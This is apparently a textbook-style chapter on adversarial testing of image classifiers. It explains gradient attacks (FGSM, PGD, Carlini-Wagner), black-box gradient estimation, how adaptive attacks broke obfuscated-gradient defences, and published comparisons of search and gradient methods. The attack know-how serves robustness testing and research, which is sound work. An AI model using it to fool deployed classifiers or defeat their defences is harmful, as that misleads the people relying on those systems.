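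Confirmed failures show that particular weaknesses exist. Testers can also use them to compare two classifiers if the seeds, limits and budget are the same and people check both sets of images. Estimating a classifier's error rate requires a correctly labelled random sample of the inputs it receives in use. If the classifier makes no errors on 300 such inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%.

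## How gradient-based attacks do the same job

A search has to try a change to find out whether it helps. A tester with white-box access can instead calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. Gradient-based attacks use this calculation to choose the next input, and the score can be the same margin that a search minimises.

### The derivative of a score with respect to every pixel

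The derivative of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the derivative is 2.5, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.025. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per input value.

A tiny network with two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, is enough to show the calculation. Its two neurons compute

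h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) = 0.8 and k = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂) = 1.1,

and its margin is 1.5h − 0.5k = 0.65. The backward pass starts at the margin, whose derivative is 1.5 with respect to h and −0.5 with respect to k. It then multiplies these numbers by the rates at which each pixel affects h and k, and adds the results:

- for x₁: 1.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × 1 = 2.5
- for x₂: 1.5 × (−1) + (−0.5) × 3 = −3

Lowering the margin therefore requires darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. Changing each by 0.1 gives x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, and the margin drops by 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, from 0.65 to 0.10, exactly as predicted from the derivatives.

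Both lines reuse the numbers 1.5 and −0.5, and the derivatives for 784 pixels could reuse them too. One backward pass through the layers therefore gives the derivative for every pixel, in a small multiple of the time that a single query takes. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) explains that training treats the input as constant and the weights as variable, while an attack does the opposite.

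The prediction holds only for small changes. If both pixels change by 0.3, the first neuron's output reaches zero before the change is complete, and the margin ends at −0.85 instead of the predicted −1.00. The derivative for x₁ is now −0.5, so darkening the first pixel further would raise the margin.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step:

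x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Here L is a loss, a score that is high when the classifier does badly, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, which rises as p_y, the probability of the correct label, falls. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative changes by exactly ε. If each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, this step increases a linear loss as much as possible, because even a pixel with a tiny derivative adds to the increase.

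Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to change the pixels of MNIST digits by ε = 0.25, or about 64 of 255 brightness levels. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, where FGSM is exact, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

On deep networks, one large step can miss errors that several small steps find, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM proved to underestimate a network's worst-case vulnerability. In tests by Carlini and Wagner, FGSM made the network give MNIST digits a randomly chosen wrong label in 42% of cases, even with different values of ε tried for each image. An attack that repeated smaller steps succeeded every time.

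### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual form of this repeated attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. The attack proceeds as follows:

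1. Pick a random point within the permitted distance of the seed.
2. Run a backward pass at that point to get the gradient.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has left the permitted range to the nearest limit, and go back to the second step.

If a pixel starts at 100 and may change by up to 8 levels, its range is 92 to 108. A step of 2 from 107 gives 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

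Like a search, PGD can stop at a local optimum. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this is by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses for a given image were similar. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much better points than PGD, although they accept that isolated better points may exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

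PGD works with any differentiable score. The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish, and *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) gives this as the reason Carlini and Wagner looked for other losses.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD look for an error within a fixed limit. Carlini and Wagner's best-known attack looks for the smallest change that causes one, by minimising

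‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′),

where f is their targeted logit-margin loss and c sets its weight against the size of the change.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and varies w instead. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, a w of 2 gives 0.98, and every other w also gives a value within the range. Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each variable, updates w using the gradient with respect to w.

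The weight c needs its own search, because the image barely changes and keeps its label if c is too small, while a large c produces an error without limiting the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that produces an error is usually a good choice, and they locate it by binary search. In their comparison of losses, they tried 20 values of c per attack, with 10,000 steps for each, although Adam came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

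The last step rounds every pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels of an image file. The changes are sometimes so small that rounding undoes the misclassification. The attack then adjusts one pixel at a time until the image is misclassified again.

### The same margin with a different next input

For an attack that accepts any wrong label, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) gives the Carlini–Wagner loss as the logit margin with a cut-off at −κ. A search can use the same score, without the cut-off, as its fitness. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* that GenAttack's fitness function resembles the Carlini–Wagner loss. A genetic algorithm and a gradient-based attack can therefore rank images the same way but generate their next images very differently.

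A linear margin shows how much the gradient is worth. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the margin is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Each pixel may change by 0.1, so each can raise or lower the margin by 0.001. A gradient step moves every pixel the right way and cuts the margin by

784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784.

If each pixel moves in a random direction instead, about half the pixels move the wrong way and the effects mostly cancel. The average change is 0, with a standard deviation of √784 × 0.001 = 0.028. The gradient step produces a change √784 = 28 times as large as this standard deviation.

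A search can improve on a single random step by trying several and keeping the best. The best of 25 would cut the margin by about 0.055 on average, or 7% of what the gradient step achieves. If the margin starts at 0.42, the gradient step is more than enough to cause an error, while a single random step has a chance of less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. A guided search could instead change one pixel at a time and learn which way to change each of the 784 pixels in 785 queries, including one for the unchanged image.

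The ratio grows with the number of inputs, but only if many of them affect the margin. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph it could be as high as 388, the square root of 150,528. If the margin depended on a single pixel, a random step would be right half the time and the ratio would be 1. Searches over short vectors lose less, because the ratio is at most 20 with the 400 latent numbers of the MNIST autoencoder and at most 3.5 with a dozen mixing weights.

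Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained networks to resist changes. A network trained on digits with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM images. They explain that random noise has an average effect of zero in any given direction, so it rarely produces a hard training example.

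Real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the path from an image to its FGSM version into the pieces on which the network is exactly linear, and found more pieces in that direction than in random ones. This result contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that both images lie on the same piece, but it is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's finding that logits change almost linearly on the way to an error, because a path can bend slightly many times and still be nearly straight. However, the factor of 28 is exact only for the linear example, and PGD has to recompute the gradient as it moves.

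### Estimating the gradient from queries

A black-box tester can estimate derivatives by changing one input value at a time. The one-sided estimate for input i is

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h,

where f is the score and h·eᵢ adds a small amount h to that input only. The full gradient of a 224 × 224 colour image therefore takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged image. ZOO, the early black-box attack mentioned above, measures on both sides of x, which is more accurate but takes two queries per input. For this reason, as Bhambri and colleagues describe, it estimates the derivative for a randomly chosen input and updates that one, and it can also restrict its changes to a lower-dimensional pattern.

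Other methods estimate the gradient by changing all the input values at once. They draw a random direction u, measure how much the score differs between x + σu and x − σu for a small σ, and repeat this for several directions. The gradient estimate is the average of the directions, each weighted by its measured difference. Bhambri and colleagues describe an attack by Ilyas and colleagues that estimates gradients this way, using natural evolution strategies, and passes them to PGD.

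The table shows how much computation one gradient takes for the 224 × 224 image. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, assuming the score is linear near x. It is also the fraction of the largest possible reduction in the score that a step of fixed Euclidean length achieves using the estimate.

| Method | Cost of one gradient | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 query and 1 backward pass | 1 |
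| One-sided differences | 150,529 queries | 1 |
| Two-sided differences | 301,056 queries | 1 |
| 5,000 random directions | 10,000 queries | about 0.18 |
| 50 random directions | 100 queries | about 0.02 |

Using a hundred times as many queries makes the estimate only ten times as good. But even an alignment of 0.02 is useful, since a single random direction typically has an alignment of 0.003 in magnitude and points the wrong way half the time.

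Lin and colleagues combine the two approaches in BMI-FGSM, the attack that Bartlett and colleagues used as a baseline. FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so BMI-FGSM searches for the signs with differential evolution. Each candidate is a grid of +1s and −1s as large as the image. The algorithm creates new grids with the usual differential step, keeping only the signs of the result. It evaluates each grid by applying it to the image and querying the classifier, then uses the best grid as the gradient's signs in an FGSM-style step.

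A tester can also train a separate network, called a substitute, to imitate the outputs of the classifier under test. Because the tester has the substitute's weights, they can compute its gradients and run a white-box attack on it. They then try the resulting images on the real classifier, where some may also cause errors.

All estimates depend on the classifier's output. If a service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, changing one pixel slightly will usually leave the score unchanged, so the estimated derivative will be zero. A larger step h can change the rounded score, but the estimate then averages the slope over a wider range.

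### Inputs and processing steps without a useful derivative

A gradient-based attack can fail even with access to the weights. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32, so brightnesses of 103 and 104 both become 96. Most small changes leave the rounded value the same, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the backward pass returns zero for every pixel. A search can still make progress by trying a brightness of 113, which rounds to 128.

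Some inputs cannot be changed in small steps. The Java programs that Applis and colleagues altered either contain an extra unused variable or don't, so there is no small step between the two versions for a derivative to describe. The same is true of a list of the permissions an Android app requests, with 1 for each requested permission and 0 for the rest. A gradient can indicate which entry to change, but the attack then has to make the whole change and check whether it helped. Counting changed pixels raises a similar difficulty, which Carlini and Wagner handle by starting with changes to many pixels, then repeatedly using the gradient to find a pixel whose change contributes little and restoring it.

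Constraints can also make a gradient step unusable. If the only allowed changes are rotations of the seed image, for example, an attack cannot change each pixel independently. It would have to follow the derivative with respect to the angle, which requires differentiable rotation software. DeepJanus draws its digits with an ordinary graphics library that provides no derivatives, and simulators usually do not provide them either. A search can still use these tools because it needs only the finished image.

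### Gradients that mislead

A gradient can also exist but give an attack no useful direction. Defensive distillation, an early defence with this effect, trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, typically 100, and removes the division afterwards. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Logits that large saturate the softmax, and the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. Earlier attacks failed, so the network appeared robust, but Carlini and Wagner's attack on the logits succeeded every time.

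Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that such cases were common. They examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits set in the original papers.

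"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three causes of unusable gradients. Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding, whose derivatives are missing or wrong. Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the image or network, because a derivative calculated for one random draw may not hold for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long calculations, in which the backward pass multiplies so many numbers that the result becomes almost zero or extremely large.

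Their warning signs are useful to anyone who runs a gradient-based attack:

- A single step works better than many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient-based attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not produce more errors, or even unlimited changes do not always produce one.

The second and third signs are a reason to run a search even when the weights are available. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so if the search finds more errors, the gradient-based attack is probably not working properly.

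### Attacks adapted to the defence

Athalye and colleagues broke most of these defences by restoring a useful gradient. For shattered gradients, they ran the real network forwards but replaced the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. In the example with multiples of 32, the backward pass would treat rounding as leaving the pixel unchanged, with a derivative of 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over several random draws.

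The table compares the accuracy that four defences kept in their developers' own tests with the accuracy after the adapted attacks.

| Defence | Repair | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each brightness as a row of 0s and 1s | Smooth approximation | 50% | 0% |
| Removing and rebuilding parts of the image | Both repairs | over 60% | 0% |
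| Random resizing and padding | Averaging | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the image with a more probable one nearby | Smooth approximation | 46% | 9% |

Both defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients use adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues create these images with PGD. Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims for this defence, and found that the network still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when each pixel could change by up to about 8 levels.

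Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had already tested them with their own adapted attacks. They found no single strategy that worked against all thirteen and concluded that adapting an attack cannot be automated. Later work has automated parts of the attack, including the choice of loss, but a tester who meets an unfamiliar defence should still expect to do some of the work by hand. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. Adversarial training has held up, but it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against types of change that were not used in training.

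An expert with white-box access can therefore often get around an obfuscated gradient. If a tester only wants to know whether an unusual classifier has any errors, a search may be quicker than working out how to repair the gradient. Most classifiers have no such defence, so attacks can use their gradients without any repair.

### DeepXplore, a testing tool that climbs a gradient

Gradients are not restricted to attacks with tiny pixel changes. DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, uses them to look for images on which several networks disagree. It starts from an unlabelled seed that all the networks assign to the same class c, picks one network j at random, and increases

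Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂f_n(x),

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The first two terms keep the other networks at c while pushing network j away from it. The last term is the activation of a neuron n that no test has activated so far. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three aims.

Suppose three networks label an image as a 9 with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, the third is network j, and λ₁ is 1. Without the neuron term, the score is 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85 = 0.85. If a gradient step changes the probabilities to 0.88, 0.79 and 0.60, the score rises to 1.07. DeepXplore repeats these steps until the networks' labels differ, then saves the image and moves on to the next seed. Pei and colleagues report that, across 15 networks, DeepXplore took less than a second per test on average on a laptop.

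DeepXplore edits the gradient before each step so that the image stays plausible. One rule imitates dirt on a lens by only letting small patches darken. For Android apps, the tool can add entries to the app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, but can't delete any, so that the app keeps working.

Another rule imitates a change in lighting. DeepXplore averages the gradient over all pixels, then brightens or darkens the whole image by the same amount, depending on the sign of the average. The gradient adds little here because it only decides whether to brighten or darken. A black-box tester could try both with two queries per network and keep the better one. The gradient saves more queries under the occlusion rules, which leave more to choose, including where to put the rectangle.

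### Following the gradient into a latent space

Gradient-based attacks can also search the latent space of a generative model. If a generator G turns a vector z into an image and the classifier evaluates that image, the backward pass can continue from the pixels through the generator to z:

∇_z L = J_G(z)ᵀ ∇ₓL,

where J_G(z) contains the rates at which each pixel responds to each latent number. For the MNIST autoencoder, one backward pass through both networks gives 400 derivatives, one for each latent number. The attack then changes z rather than the pixels, and the generator draws the next digit.

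Athalye and colleagues used this idea against Defense-GAN, which replaces every image with a similar one from a generator before classifying it. The defence assumes that the generator cannot produce misleading images. Athalye and colleagues found vectors z whose images G(z) looked almost the same as a real digit but received a different label. A perfect version of the defence would leave such images unchanged and misclassify them. The real version does not reproduce the images exactly, so the researchers needed a second attack, which succeeded 45% of the time.

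Here the tester needs white-box access to the classifier, the generator's weights, and a differentiable path through the generator. Backpropagating through an autoencoder or a GAN is straightforward. With a diffusion model, the backward pass has to go through every denoising step, which takes more memory and risks vanishing or exploding gradients. The oracle problem also remains, since following the gradient can turn a 9 into a real 4, just as a search can.

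## What direct comparisons of search and gradients have found

On a linear score with 784 pixels, one gradient step changes the score 28 times as much as a typical random step, so a gradient-based attack should beat a search whenever the tester has the weights. Few experiments test this directly. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes gradient-based attacks as the most widely studied attacks on classifiers. However, researchers typically study them with white-box access, while black-box studies mostly compare black-box methods with each other. Many published comparisons therefore involve estimated gradients, or tools that differ in much more than their use of derivatives.

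### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both methods should attack the same trained network from the same seeds, and the network should label every unmodified seed correctly. They also need the same limit on how much they can change each image. An attack that may change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels has an advantage over one restricted to 8, regardless of how each picks its next image.

Computation is harder to equalise, because a search uses only queries, while a gradient-based attack also uses backward passes. If a backward pass takes as long as two queries, each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes as long as three, and 100 steps take as long as 300. A search allowed 6,250 queries would then have about 20 times as much computation. The methods also need different access to the model. A white-box attack shows which errors exist within the limit, but a tester who can only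 send queries cannot run one.

The last condition is to count only the misclassifications that people confirm as errors, because the tool that finds the most misclassifications may have the fewest confirmed ones. Confirmation matters less when each pixel may change by only a few levels, since such changes rarely alter what an image shows.

### Four test generators compared in 2025

Mzoughi and colleagues ran four tools on the same three networks: LeNet-5 on MNIST, VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and EfficientNetB3 on ImageNet. They used 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset, split into ten groups of 100, and kept each tool's default settings.

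Two of the tools use search: DeepHunter repeatedly alters images and keeps those that raise coverage, and SINVAD searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE). DeepFault uses derivatives to change an image so that it more strongly activates "suspicious" neurons, whose activity is associated with wrong answers. AdvGAN trains a generator network to produce a misleading change for any image in a single pass. Mzoughi and colleagues class AdvGAN as black-box, but training its generator to fool a classifier normally requires derivatives from that classifier or from a substitute.

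The table gives the percentage of seeds for which each tool found a misclassification, followed by the average time per image in seconds.

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% / 2.2 | 72.0% / 46 | 34.0% / 1,080 |
| SINVAD | 89.0% / 58 | 52.3% / 87 | 100% / 540 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% / 0.2 | 90.0% / 1.0 | 42.6% / 743 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% / 16 | 83.8% / 25 | 32.0% / 60 |

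AdvGAN ranks first on MNIST and DeepFault on CIFAR-10. SINVAD scored 100% on ImageNet, but that result does not count because of the invalid images mentioned earlier, so DeepFault ranks first there too. However, DeepFault almost never succeeded on MNIST. Neither search-based nor gradient-based tools perform better overall.

The tools worked under different limits on how much they could change an image, which may explain part of the ranking. On MNIST, AdvGAN's average change was about 30 times as large as DeepFault's (3.83 against 0.13 on the study's measure). Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that DeepFault's strategy does not suit such a simple dataset, but its default settings may have allowed too little change. On ImageNet, AdvGAN made by far the smallest changes of the four tools (1.28 on average, against 5.79 for DeepFault and 12.26 for DeepHunter), so its last place there does not prove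 that the method is weak.

The time measurements have a similar problem, because SINVAD's time per image depends on the number of seeds. Mzoughi and colleagues timed each tool on ten seeds and attributed SINVAD's slowness on the smaller datasets mainly to training its VAE. At 57.6 seconds each, ten MNIST seeds take 576 seconds. If all of that were training, spreading it over 1,000 seeds would reduce the time to about 0.6 seconds per image.

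DeepFault succeeded on CIFAR-10, but its images differed most from their seeds on LPIPS (0.61), while DeepHunter's differed least (0.23). No human raters checked whether the images still showed the original objects, so we can't tell from the study how many real errors each tool found. The study also did not include the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or PGD.

### Using gradients to choose where to search

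*XMutant* (2025) describes a test generator that uses derivatives to guide a search over curves. It represents a digit with the same kind of curves as DeepJanus. DeepJanus moves a randomly chosen control point in a random direction, while XMutant first computes a heatmap of the pixels that most influence the classifier. For digits, all the methods it uses to compute the heatmap rely on derivatives.

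In one version, XMutant assigns every pixel to a nearby control point and gives each point the weight

w = Σ H(p) / max(1, d(p)),

where H(p) is the heat of pixel p and d(p) its distance from the control point. Suppose one control point has two pixels, with heat 0.9 at distance 1 and heat 0.6 at distance 2. Its weight is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. If the only other control point has a weight of 0.3, XMutant picks the first with a probability of 1.2 / 1.5, or 80%. It then moves the point towards the centre of the heat around it and redraws the digit.

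Comparing XMutant with DeepJanus is a well-controlled test of what derivatives add to a search, because both started from the same seeds, used the same representation and drew the size of each move from the same range. The seeds were 2,000 MNIST digits, minus 23 that the classifier already misclassified, and each search had up to 1,000 rounds. XMutant produced up to 125% more failures than DeepJanus within 500 rounds. The study also reports that XMutant was up to seven times as fast, but it measures efficiency by the area under the curve of failures against rounds. This leaves out the time XMutant needs to compute its heatmaps, which the study examines separately. Human assessors judged about 90% of XMutant's digits valid and about 70% label-preserving.

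The same idea works on text, even though words cannot be changed by small amounts. For film reviews, the search replaces a word with a synonym or adds one, for example turning "promptly" into "promptly and quickly". The classifier converts each word into a vector, and derivatives can be computed for the vectors but not for the words themselves. XMutant therefore combines the derivatives for each word's vector into a single score. The scores indicate which word to change but not how to change it, so the search still has to try alternatives. On reviews, XMutant found up to 208% more failures than random choice. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked these texts in place of people.

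*XMutant* also compares its tool with three gradient-guided tools that change pixels directly: FGSM, DeepXplore and DLFuzz. The researchers raised FGSM's strength step by step up to 20%, since stronger noise made the digits unrecognisable, and left the other two tools at their default settings. They measured realism by how closely the generated images clustered around real ones and by what share of real images had a generated image nearby. They conclude that the pixel tools produced only corrupted images, while XMutant's images stayed closer to real handwriting.

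XMutant and DLFuzz both use derivatives, so comparing them is a comparison of representations. Corrupted images can also be good tests. In Riccio and Tonella's study, people confirmed more of DLFuzz's MNIST failures than of DeepJanus's. DLFuzz's images would be better for testing how a classifier handles noisy scans, and XMutant's for unusual handwriting.

### Estimated gradients and pixel search on the same budget

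Black-box attacks that use the classifier's scores fall into two groups, which *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls gradient estimation and random search. Gradient estimation attacks pass their estimates to PGD, while random search keeps any change that improves the score.

Zhang and colleagues compared search and gradient attacks under closely matched conditions. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset and let each pixel change by at most 8 of 255 levels. Every attack had the same query limit, which was 20,000 for CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers and 10,000 for ImageNet. They tried several settings for each attack and kept the best.

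The two gradient-estimation attacks were QL-NES, which used 100 random samples per estimate, and Bandits, which also draws on earlier estimates and on the similarity of neighbouring pixels. Of the three searches, SimBA picks one vector at a time from a fixed set and adds it to the image or subtracts it. The Parsimonious attack and DeepSearch move groups of pixels to their upper or lower limits.

The table gives each attack's success rate, then the average number of queries in successful runs. The defended network's developers trained it on PGD images.

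| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary network | CIFAR-10, defended network | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| QL-NES | 52.8% / 1,360 | 30.1% / 4,408 | 90.3% / 2,300 |
| Bandits | 92.6% / 838 | 39.2% / 2,952 | 92.1% / 930 |
| SimBA | 71.6% / 1,311 | 41.2% / 2,425 | 61.0% / 4,379 |
| Parsimonious | 100% / 339 | 47.4% / 1,228 | 98.3% / 660 |
| DeepSearch | 100% / 247 | 47.7% / 963 | 99.3% / 561 |

The two searches over groups of pixels beat both gradient estimators on every network and used fewer queries. The gap was widest on the defended SVHN network, where DeepSearch succeeded for 83.1% of images and Bandits for 55.3%. One likely reason is that an estimator must use queries to measure a slope before it can move, while a grouped search directly measures the effect of a full-sized move.

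However, search did not always do better than gradient estimation. SimBA did much worse than Bandits on both undefended networks in the table. It is designed to keep the Euclidean distance small, and by that measure its ImageNet changes were the smallest of all (0.67%, against 1.75% for QL-NES and 3.05% for DeepSearch). A limit on Euclidean distance might have produced a different ranking. On the defended CIFAR-10 network, DeepSearch led the Parsimonious attack by only three images out of 1,000.

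Zhang and colleagues also claim that DeepSearch makes the subtlest changes. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its largest pixel change averaged 1.64% of the image's highest pixel value, about half of SimBA's and the Parsimonious attack's 3.36%. But after finding an error, DeepSearch took the extra step of repeatedly shrinking the change for as long as the image stayed misclassified, and the query counts leave this step out. A similar step could have followed any of the other attacks. QL-NES had a lower average of 1.24%, but it succeeded on fewer images. On the images where both succeeded, DeepSearch averaged 1.2%, practically the same.

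Zhang and colleagues did not run an attack with true gradients, but results on the defended network allow a rough comparison. Mądry and colleagues report that their larger CIFAR-10 network labels about 87% of unaltered images correctly. If DeepSearch fools 47.7% of those, the network's accuracy falls to 0.87 × 0.523, or about 46%, close to the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured with white-box access. The images and attack details differ, so the one-point difference is not meaningful. Still, the similarity suggests that a good black-box search can find most of what PGD finds on small images, using about a thousand queries per success.

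### BMI-FGSM against Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO

Bartlett and colleagues' 2023 study found the largest advantage for search. It compared two search methods, Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO, with BMI-FGSM, the black-box attack that estimates the signs of the gradient with differential evolution. Pixel-SOO evolves short lists of altered pixels and scores them by the margin remaining before the label changes. Pixel-MOO also minimises the number of altered pixels.

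The comparison used 50 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. VGG19 had to label each one correctly with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, which excluded both ambiguous photographs and those it was most certain about. Each method attacked each photograph ten times on a related network, VGG16, with 20 candidates for up to 400 rounds.

The table shows the published results. The third row adds an average over only the 11 photographs on which BMI-FGSM succeeded, calculated from the results for each photograph. All averages use one median per photograph.

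| | BMI-FGSM | Pixel-SOO | Pixel-MOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with at least one success, of 50 | 11 | 50 | 50 |
| Average pixels changed, as published | 8,872 | 67 | 54 |
| Average pixels changed, same 11 photographs | 8,458 | 37 | 31 |
| Average rounds, as published | 178 | 32 | 90 |
| Average running time in seconds | 1,857 | 176 | 547 |

The published average of 8,872 leaves out the first photograph in the list, and including it lowers the average to 8,458. Averaging over the same 11 photographs also lowers the figures for the two pixel searches, because these photographs were easier than the rest. The figures still differ by a factor of more than 200.

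#### Why the gap overstates the case for search

BMI-FGSM had far less computation than its designers intended. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that it needs hundreds of candidates and thousands of rounds. Even 100 candidates for 1,000 rounds would take 100,000 evaluations, compared with the 8,000 available here. Having too few evaluations hurts BMI-FGSM more than it hurts the pixel searches, because each BMI-FGSM candidate is a grid of signs covering the whole photograph, while a pixel search can start with one or two altered pixels. Lin and colleagues, who developed BMI-FGSM and presumably gave it enough evaluations, reported that it outperformed earlier black-box and white-box attacks.

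The running times are not comparable, because Bartlett and colleagues could not get the BMI-FGSM code to use their graphics cards. It ran on ordinary processors, while the pixel searches ran on the cards.

The seed photographs raise further doubts. One of the 11 successes is the grey fox that the network had misclassified before the attack began. Another photograph has a median of zero rounds, which suggests that the network may have misclassified it from the start too. BMI-FGSM also failed to load one photograph, so it attempted only 49. A fault in how the code prepares images could also affect its failed attacks, in which case the test would partly measure a software problem.

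Counting changed pixels favours methods that change a few pixels by a lot. Suppose one attack changes 25 greyscale pixels by 200 levels each, and another changes 4,325 pixels by 4 levels each. The first changes far fewer pixels, but its Euclidean distance from the seed is √25 × 200 = 1,000, compared with √4,325 × 4 = 263 for the second, and its largest change is 50 times as big. A person might notice the 25 bright dots but miss the faint noise. BMI-FGSM makes this kind of faint, widespread change, and its score does not reward leaving pixels unchanged.

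Bartlett and colleagues did not test any attack that uses true gradients. They also dropped BMI-FGSM for the other four networks. Its code did not support two of them, and on the ResNet networks a single run often took more than seven hours and often found nothing. The direct comparison therefore covers only one network and one underpowered competing attack. It shows that a simple pixel search can succeed with a small budget, but it is poor evidence that search beats gradients.

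#### Speed or fewer pixels

The comparison between Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO is more reliable because the two methods share the same operators, hardware and budget. With VGG16, Pixel-SOO succeeded in all ten runs on every photograph, while Pixel-MOO failed in some runs on about a fifth of the photographs. Pixel-SOO had a significantly higher success rate on 6 to 17 of the 50 photographs, depending on which of the five networks was tested, and Pixel-MOO did not have a significantly higher rate on any. But Pixel-MOO changed significantly fewer pixels on 31 to 36 photographs per network.

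*Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) extended the experiment to 150 photographs and five search algorithms, with up to 600 rounds per run. Each algorithm ran ten times per photograph on each of five networks, for 37,500 runs in total. The single-score search again had the highest success rate and was the fastest. Of the four algorithms that also minimised the number of changed pixels, the one based on NSGA-II changed the fewest. MOEA/D, which splits the problem into many weighted sums, came close to the single-score search in success rate but changed the most pixels.

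Bartlett and colleagues then cleaned up the results by picking an altered pixel at random and moving its colour back towards the original in steps of 20%, as long as the image stayed misclassified. If the correct label returned, they undid the last step and tried another pixel. Once a pixel was back to its original colour, they removed it from the list of altered pixels. They stopped after 30 unsuccessful attempts in a row, or at a fixed limit. This reduced both the number of altered pixels and the total colour difference, so some of the searches' changes were unnecessary. A fair comparison of the size of changes should therefore apply the same clean-up to every method.

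The 2024 study did not rerun BMI-FGSM or add another gradient-based attack, so it helps a tester choose between search methods but does not resolve the doubts about the earlier comparison.

### Combining both methods in AutoAttack

A tester who has the model's weights can use both gradients and search. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs three gradient-based attacks and one search-based attack, and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

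The first two attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. It can find an error when an attack that only increases a loss within the limit gets stuck. The fourth is Square Attack, the random local search over squares of pixels. It needs no derivatives, so it still works when a defence has made them useless.

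Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the network misclassify. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images correctly, and the first attack fools it on 450. The second adds 30, the third 2 and Square Attack 1, which leaves 517 images, or 51.7%, still classified correctly. Square Attack could still be a strong method despite its single success, because it was never tried on the 482 images where the earlier attacks had succeeded. If it had added 200 instead, the tester would have reason to suspect that the first three attacks had relied on misleading gradients.

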